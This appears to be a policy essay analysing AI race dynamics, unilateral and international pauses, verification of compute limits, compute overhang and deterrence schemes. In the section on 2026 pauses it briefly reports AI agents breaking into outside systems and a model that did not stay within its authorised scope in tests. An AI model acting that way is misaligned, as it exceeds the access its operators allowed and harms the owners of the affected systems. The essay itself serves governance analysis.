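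An older model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to contradict this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when the teams know more about one another, because teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from skimping. But these teams make that choice only once, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model knowledge helps because a company can respond to what it sees. Openness about progress is therefore most useful when companies have time to react, and could do harm in the last weeks of a close race.

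All of these models treat racing as harmful whenever it is faster than a common rule would allow. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when that is true, using an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever approach, careful or careless, is doing best. If someone can win soon, careless developers tend to win, but a regulator improves matters only at some levels of risk. If the risk is high enough, careless developers do worse, so developers avoid carelessness without regulation. If the risk is low, society may do better with the faster technology. In longer races, a regulator should even encourage risk-taking under some conditions. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races due to end soonest most need regulation, and that a single rule for all races would do badly. Their model suits competition within a particular field of AI better than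 it suits a danger to everyone, but it is a good reason not to assume that every fast-moving field needs a limit.

The kind of rule matters too. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a compulsory waiting period before release would backfire. If two companies would each release after 12 months and the law adds a three-month wait, they freeze their models at month 9 to keep their place, and the public gets a less finished model on the same date. A minimum safety standard avoids this. The result assumes that developers stop improving a model once they submit it, and that more development always makes a model safer, whereas most of the race models assume the opposite.

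### The pauses and pledges of 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, as Qi recounts. Gan's figures suggest this was too strong, because one company's restraint helps everyone a little and its competitors most. It would have been more accurate for Kaplan to say that restraint put Anthropic at a disadvantage. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company won't pause under the new policy if it lacks a significant lead, which is close to how a company in a race model would behave.

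Both companies nevertheless held back later in the year, after their agents had broken into outside systems. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

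Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same week that OpenAI widened its pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. There is no sign that OpenAI's pauses slowed anyone else down. The releases also don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage, since the companies must have started work on these models long before.

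These pauses are weak evidence about longer ones because they put the companies at so little disadvantage. By Gan's formula, arriving half a month late lowers a company's chance of the prize from 33.3 percent to 32.5 percent, while arriving a year late lowers it to 17 percent. A company might easily accept the smaller loss to fix a fault in its own systems, especially with governments and customers watching. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until at least January is a better test, since the delay was longer and no incident prompted it. But OpenAI had already delayed training for its own reasons, so we can't tell from the overlap whether either company slowed down because the other did.

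In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to get around the problem by asking everyone for restraint. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Fudenberg and Koh count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who voiced support.

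Nobody had yet promised to slow down, but evaluators are a sensible place to begin if restraint fails mainly because companies can't see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an evaluator who reports on unreleased models shortens the time in which a company can race unseen. This effect depends on competitors learning what the evaluator finds, and they would learn nothing from a confidential report to the company's own board.

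The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same gap. The president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't mention speed.

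Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still make companies do more safety work. If all three spent 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger, but the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4 percent.

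The companies could in principle write such a rule at the regular meetings the accord provides for, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. A government can avoid this antitrust problem by setting the limit itself.

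### One country slowing down alone

A national limit applies to every company in the country, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival. The AI Futures Project proposes four options, which differ mainly in what officials would have to check.

| Option | How officials would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can stockpile training data and keep improving their methods by hand |
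| Minimum shares, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors inside the companies check the shares, and companies publish the safety work | Researchers may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish |
| AI research only with models at least about nine months old | Auditors judge whether a model is helping with AI research | Exceptions for safety work are easy to abuse |
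| Cap on risk | Independent assessors with an employee's access estimate each company's risk | Companies can pressure assessors, and a government can use the cap to punish a company it dislikes |

Under the second option's publishing requirement, officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors. This is Gan's argument about openness applied on a small scale. The group would start the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

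The third option has the most effect if AI research is about to speed itself up, and little effect otherwise. Sceptics who don't expect that speed-up could therefore agree to it without giving up much. It would also tend to give the public access to models before companies could use them to build the next ones, which would give everyone else more time to notice problems.

The American lead over China limits what the United States can achieve by slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if America halted, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. During an American pause, they would have fewer new algorithms and models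 to copy.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much those months could reduce the risk. The table shows the risk when every company uses the same research share and safety research stays at 5 percent.

| Delay to the end of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 4 months | 66% |
| 10 months | 53% |
| 12 months | 47% |
| 51 months | 6% |

A four-month slowdown achieves little, and even a year-long one leaves a risk that nobody would accept in another industry. A country could get more from the same year by moving idle computers into safety research, as Gan's learn-then-replay policy does. But these figures cover only the danger from the companies that slow down. If China caught up while safety was still poor, its companies would add a risk that American rules could not control.

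The group argues that slowing down may protect the lead from theft if companies use the time to improve their security. It adds that China may slow down too, since it also wants AI to be safe, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent.

That last reply is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the US government knowing how advanced China's secret models are and restarting quickly. The one-year estimate is also for a full halt, whereas American companies that only slowed down would keep releasing models for others to copy.

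The Trump administration rejects the idea. Its AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance, and Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Lawfare reports. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

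The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose that losing the lead to China would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, the delay is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than 56 percentage points. If the delay cuts the risk from 5 to 2 percent, a rise of more than 6 points makes it a mistake. Someone who shares the administration's fear of China and accepts AI researchers' median estimate of the danger could reasonably oppose slowing down alone. The argument is much weaker against a limit that China shares.

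Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects on different grounds. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models over safety and security worries. Companies can do this, and several did in 2026. It works well when the harm would fall on the company responsible, but when it would fall mostly on others, the race models predict that each company will hold back too little, even if its managers are sincere.

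### Why holding back needs everybody

Greed isn't necessary for any of this to go wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the reason in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that ten developers could each build a system that would do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

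1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

With three developers, it is 27 percent. The most optimistic developer in effect makes the decision, and is also the most likely to be mistaken.

One developer can expose everyone to a dangerous AI system by releasing it, so preventing that requires every developer capable of building it to hold back. If there are ten such developers and they decide independently, each has to be about 99 percent reliable for a 90 percent chance that all ten refrain. Wrongly releasing a dangerous system also does more harm than needlessly withholding a safe one, because competitors will usually supply something similar to what was withheld.

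Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, even when they feel sure of their own judgment. If the ten developers agreed to go ahead only when at least six of them thought the system was safe, the chance of a mistake would drop from 65 percent to about one in 7,000.

That figure assumes they err independently. Developers who rely on the same flawed test will tend to be wrong together, and if all ten always made the same mistake, the vote would bring the chance down only to 10 percent. AI companies also have a common financial interest in believing their systems are safe, so a vote among them would be worth much less than one that included people with no stake in the answer.

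## Why international agreement takes time and what lateness costs

A limit that China shared would answer most of the American objections to slowing down, but no government can adopt one by itself. States have to agree roughly on what the danger is, negotiate terms, find a way to check on each other, and decide how to respond to cheating. Rivals have done this before, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982, signed it in 1991, and brought it into force in 1994. If talks on AI opened now and went at the same speed, a treaty would take effect in about 2039. Even the latest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder is nine years earlier than that.

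### From a shared danger to shared terms

Even a promise between governments to warn each other about AI incidents takes preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says the US and China would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Even after the Medicare breach, Australia did not plan to introduce its reporting bills until 2027.

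The argument over a threshold is about what the danger is. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Two governments could therefore both support the channel but disagree about whether any incident in 2026 warranted using it.

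Negotiations tend to go faster with fewer parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. In November 2025, MIRI's researchers believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they warned that better AI methods could weaken it and saw no political will for it yet.

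Starting with the two leading countries postpones part of the negotiation. Other states would still have to accept limits they didn't write, and any country with enough chips could host the work those two had banned.

Enforcement needs its own preparation. Most proposals resemble existing treaties, according to the survey *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Under these, a violation might lead to sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. In other proposals, the members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would work much faster than sanctions, but engineers would first have to install the locks in every large data centre, and each government would have to let its rival shut down computers that its economy depends on.

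### Verification has the longest lead time

A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Verification therefore needs the cooperation of the inspected country and has to protect its commercial and military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

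| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause or a limit on training falls in the fourth row. One way to check compliance would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Computers there could test confidential records for violations without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

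The five-year estimate is a judgment, since nobody has built such a system at scale. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split training across many small sites and that spies and armies use the same kinds of chips. A treaty that covered only very large civilian sites might be ready sooner. But the five years start when governments fund the work, so delays in funding would make the total wait longer.

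Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of the technology in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The methods that rely on people could probably start first and would give a hurried agreement some protection until the hardware was ready.

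Engineers can start developing verification methods before there is a treaty. If negotiating terms takes two years and developing verification takes five, doing one after the other takes seven years. A government that starts the engineering now could open talks in three years and have both ready in five.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for an American–Chinese agreement, leaves enough time for this. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres during the pause. The six years between the agreement and the pause would cover the Oxford estimate with a year to spare, but only if the agreement already slows development a great deal, since the group's full-speed takeoff lasts just 18 months.

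### How a compute cap loosens over time

Most draft treaties, including MIRI's, limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Chips are easier to count than ideas. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken

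g^t

times as much computing power when negotiators set it.

| Years since negotiators set the cap | Too loose by, at threefold yearly gains | Too loose by, at sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

A threefold annual rate is close to the historical one. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The sixfold rate is a guess at what might happen if AI systems sped up the research.

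Negotiators can deal with some of this by lowering the cap every year, but they can't lower it forever, because small training runs are hard to find. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, their summary of the 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an enforceable agreement has to stop anyone from escaping its controls, stop anyone from acquiring chips outside them, and find capacity that is already hidden. Finding hidden capacity is the hardest part. They estimate that it probably fails at about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 of the Nvidia chips that were the industry's standard in 2023), even if nobody actively conceals anything. Active concealment may raise that number.

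Together, the two results mean that an agreement would work only for a limited time. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 270,000 H100-equivalents today. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the same run will need only 10,000 in three years, and inspectors will no longer be able to rely on finding it. The figures in the other rows are also hypothetical.

| H100-equivalents a dangerous run needs today | Years until it needs 10,000, at threefold gains | At sixfold gains |
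|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 270,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

All of these dates are less than five years away, so a verification system that took five years to build would be ready only after hidden runs had become too small to catch reliably. This is the strongest technical reason to act early, but the figures may exaggerate it. Researchers made their past gains while free to run enormous experiments, and a treaty that stopped those experiments would slow progress, which is why MIRI's draft covers research as well as training. Detection might also improve enough to find smaller runs.

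Chips spread while countries negotiate. If inspectors miss 1 percent of a world stock equivalent to a million H100s, they miss the equivalent of 10,000, which is right at the breakdown point. If the stock doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his models, missing 1 percent two years later means missing 160,000. An early register of chips is therefore much more useful than an equally careful late one, because new chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later.

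AI chips also get harder to track as more countries make them. American export controls keep China from buying the best chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China is ordering few of the chips it can buy while it builds up its own industry. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. The more they catch up, the less an agreement can rely on the sales records of a few American and Taiwanese companies.

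### How long both sides could keep a pause

A pause also has to work even if one side might cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to his takeoff model. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause but keep doing safety research, it falls to 27 percent with a 12-month pause and 7 percent with a 24-month pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower's takeoff remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

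Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more of it. It then reaches the frozen frontier faster, even though the visible gap between it and the frontier hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less and less time to detect the cheating and respond, a period Gan calls the response window.

In his model, each country stays honest only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it within the window, and it pays for inspectors only if cooperating is worth more to it than racing. An agreement can hold if

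ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

Here w is the response window in months. C, R and T are the values a country places on mutual restraint, on an open race, and on cheating while its rival does not respond. η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, which would expose a cheat once a month on average. The left side of the inequality is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country will pay for.

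Gan's illustrative values are 2.5 for C, 1 for R, 3.2 for T and 27 for η. The temptation ξ is then ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, and neither country will pay for more than 0.056 units of monitoring. The agreement can hold only while the window is longer than 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
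| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window gets too short at month 18.9. Until then, the inspectors don't have to be very good. At the start, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that gets caught ends up in the race it wanted to avoid. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and few governments would be comfortable with that, however sound the incentives.

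Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change from the baseline | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
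| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

A two-month delay in responding therefore shortens the life of the agreement by eight months. Countries that froze development before building their inspection system would do even worse. Verification may take years, far longer than 18.9 months, so the inspectors have to be ready on the first day. A five-year pause like Plan A's would need much cheaper monitoring than in the baseline, or some other way to keep the window open. If the treaty also stopped the growth of computing power, the window wouldn't shrink at all.

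These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration and on counting being overtaken as a defeat in itself. In his simulation, if the leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats, the leader falls behind for a while but still finishes takeoff first. The short dates apply if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, perhaps because the follower can use it to attack the leader's computers.

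### Bargaining before anyone knows the winner

Some negotiations are easier before the parties know who will win. If two countries compete for a prize worth 100 and each has an even chance, an equal split gives each of them 50, the same as it could expect from racing, and lets both avoid the danger of racing. If one side comes to believe its chance is 80 percent, an equal split gives it 30 less than it expects from racing. The countries can still make an unequal deal, but they have to agree on how unequal, and both have a reason to exaggerate their progress.

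Gan's game partly supports this. In the baseline, each country gets half of the control over the future if they race. If the leader gets 55 percent instead, the agreement can hold only until month 10.8, and at 60 percent only until month 2.9. The follower gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat.

But an uncertain outcome is different from an even match. If the countries are equally capable, neither has a lead to protect it when the other cheats. If winning decisively takes a 12-month lead, they can keep an agreement until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, they can't keep one at all. Uncertainty can also make governments hopeful instead of cautious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation.

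The argument for waiting is that governments won't accept real limits until they feel the danger. Gan's formulas show how much their perception of the danger could matter. In his baseline, governments believe that an open race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, a one-sided advance 20 percent, and mutual restraint 10 percent. If they believed that a race carried only 20 percent and a one-sided advance 15 percent, the agreement would require a response window of 21.6 months. The follower's catch-up time provides only 12 months at the start, so the agreement would fail immediately.

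Greater fear of a race doesn't always help an agreement hold, though. If a race would be as deadly as in the takeoff scenario, at 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race more survivable, so the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

An early start and a frightened public therefore both help, but they rarely occur at the same time. Two attempts to control a dangerous technology are often cited on either side of the debate over when to act.

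### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in producing nuclear energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would have inspectors, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

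Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls later. The veto would stay. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

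The plan came early in date but late for bargaining, because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working hard to get it. Its failure is therefore a poor test of early agreements, although people who doubt them cite it. Accepting the plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its own programme while the Americans still had the bombs and knew how to make them. A lack of fear doesn't explain the failure either, since everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

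The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to start sooner. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anybody had one. They refused, so nobody knows whether telling the Soviets then would have worked. Stalin's government was secretive and hostile to inspection, which would have been a problem at any date.

The quarrel over who should go first would recur with AI. A leader won't stop before it can check on the follower, and a follower won't open its data centres while the leader keeps advancing. A treaty could avoid this by having both obligations start on the same day, but only if the verification equipment already works.

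### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer came at a much later stage of the problem. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, countries signed a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, and it took effect in January 1989.

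Governments signed the Montreal Protocol some months before scientists established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Its first limits were too weak, since they would only have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But the protocol included a procedure for tightening them as the science improved, and by 1992 governments had agreed that rich countries would stop producing the main CFCs by 1996.

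Newman and colleagues (2009) found in a simulation that, without regulation, two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Both studies compare the treaty with no treaty, so they don't measure the harm done by the 13-year delay. One sign of that harm is the slow recovery of Antarctic ozone, which the official scientific assessment in 2022 expected to return to its 1980 level only in about 2066. At least some of the delay was avoidable, because American manufacturers had found substitutes for most CFC sprays by 1978.

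Waiting until people felt the danger seems to have worked for ozone, since the hole made the threat vivid and a treaty followed within two and a half years. It worked because the ozone layer could withstand the delay. CFCs also had substitutes and gave no country a way to dominate another. Neither is true of AI, and a loss of control might not be reversible.

Verification was easier too, because anyone can measure CFCs in the air. Even so, when emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012, scientists didn't report it until 2018, and they needed another year to trace much of the rise to eastern China. A response that slow would come too late in Gan's model, where the window is at most a year.

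The protocol's method for changing its limits is probably its most useful feature for AI. States could agree on a loose cap while the danger still seems distant and have it fall automatically every year unless they vote to stop it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by two thirds a year to stay equally strict. Governments that aren't yet frightened might sign such a treaty because it would restrict them very little at first, and they wouldn't need a new negotiation each time the algorithms improved.

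### The talks of 2026

The United States and China spent most of 2026 arranging talks on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they decided on a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In late September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue, though officials had also met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

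Bessent described the plan for the next meeting on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, so the exchange took place by the deadline at the leaders' level. Press accounts of the summit don't mention specialists comparing tests or a working incident channel.

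Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues also think military AI will remain the hardest area to verify even after five years of work, which makes it an unpromising place to start if the aim is a checkable agreement.

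Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, after months of insisting that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days before. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

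Six months of talks have made some progress towards a shared view of the danger, but have produced no public terms for limiting AI development. That isn't slow by the standards of arms control, and it took 11 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and that treaty set no limits on them. But the public argument over who leads in AI has continued during the talks. Bessent himself says that American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

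Some of the preparation doesn't depend on the two presidents. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July by employees of frontier AI companies, supported developing the tools for pacing before anyone has to use them. Monitoring hardware, a register of chips and trained inspectors would all qualify. These companies already run many of the world's largest data centres, so they could test the equipment there while diplomats negotiate terms.

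## How a pause ends, and how a badly timed one does harm

Inspectors can tell governments whether companies are obeying a pause, but governments also need to decide when to end it. Under most proposals for limiting AI development, the limits would eventually end. A company that resumes will have more chips than when it stopped, and probably some untried ideas. This stock of unused computing power and ideas is called an overhang, and it can make progress after a pause faster than the progress the pause prevented.

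### How an overhang builds up

In Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months. A company that pauses for one year therefore resumes with four times as much, and one that pauses for three years resumes with 64 times as much. More computing power makes research faster, though less than proportionally. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a research group's critique of Plan A. If computing power grows by a factor of K, progress then speeds up by a factor of about

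K^0.7

because 10^0.7 is about 5. The table applies this to the 18-month takeoff from the earlier examples. The last two columns assume that chip production slows during the pause, so that computing power doubles only every two years.

| Length of pause | Computing power afterwards, doubling every 6 months | Length of takeoff | Computing power afterwards, doubling every 2 years | Length of takeoff |
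|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 18 months | Unchanged | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 6.8 months | 1.4 times | 14 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 1 month | 2.8 times | 8.7 months |

At the faster rate, a one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by less than a month, because the company later makes up about 11 of the 12 months. The pause gives the company more time with its first model but less time late in takeoff, which is worthwhile only if the early lessons stay useful.

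Gan finds that an early pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything, but he assumes that a company can take each step faster without making it riskier. With his even split between state and step hazard, rushing would cancel the gain if it raised the step hazard by only about a quarter.

Improvements in training methods can also accumulate during a pause. If researchers kept making training three times as efficient each year but nobody used the improvements, a three-year pause would build up a 27-fold efficiency gain on top of the 64-fold growth in computing power. The efficiency gain would be smaller if the pause also stopped large experiments.

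Chip production has the largest effect on the size of the jump, and a company that pauses alone can't control it. How the company uses its chips during the pause matters less than one might expect. If they are serving customers, the company can move them back to research as soon as the pause ends. Using them for safety research leaves the company with just as many chips, though it learns more about how to use them safely.

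A limit that continues after the pause can prevent the jump. Gan's replay identity implies that a company that used to spend half its computing power on capability research could return to its old pace after three years by spending only 0.8 percent. Competitors who have been waiting would want to use far more than that, so a pause with no limit afterward may well end in a race.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

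The AI Futures Project worries about overhang mainly under international agreements, which could last for decades. If one then collapsed, the accumulated computing power could drive a very fast takeoff.

Plan A would build up a great deal of it, because the plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets hardware keep growing. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, and a joint body would forbid the dangerous ones, so anyone who cheated could adopt all the forbidden methods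 at once.

The AI Futures Project's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computers if they caught the other cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. Each country would also put its chip factories and robots in zones that the other could easily destroy.

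Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a predecessor to this idea, a deterrence scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Under Plan A, the two sides would agree to make that sabotage easier, so that neither could hope to get away with cheating.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a country that needs several days to detect it and several more to respond may be too late. A cheating country could copy its models and methods elsewhere before its data centres were bombed, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to guard the buildings. A third power makes the arrangement harder still. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

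The most serious problem is that the victim of cheating might not want to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

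China would have another reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal against American cheating, because doing so would leave it further behind. In Plan A, the United States has a little under twice China's computing power in 2040, but ten times as much in the reserves that neither side can destroy. China would enforce the deal only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast takeoff might be catastrophic for everyone, and new leaders might not believe that.

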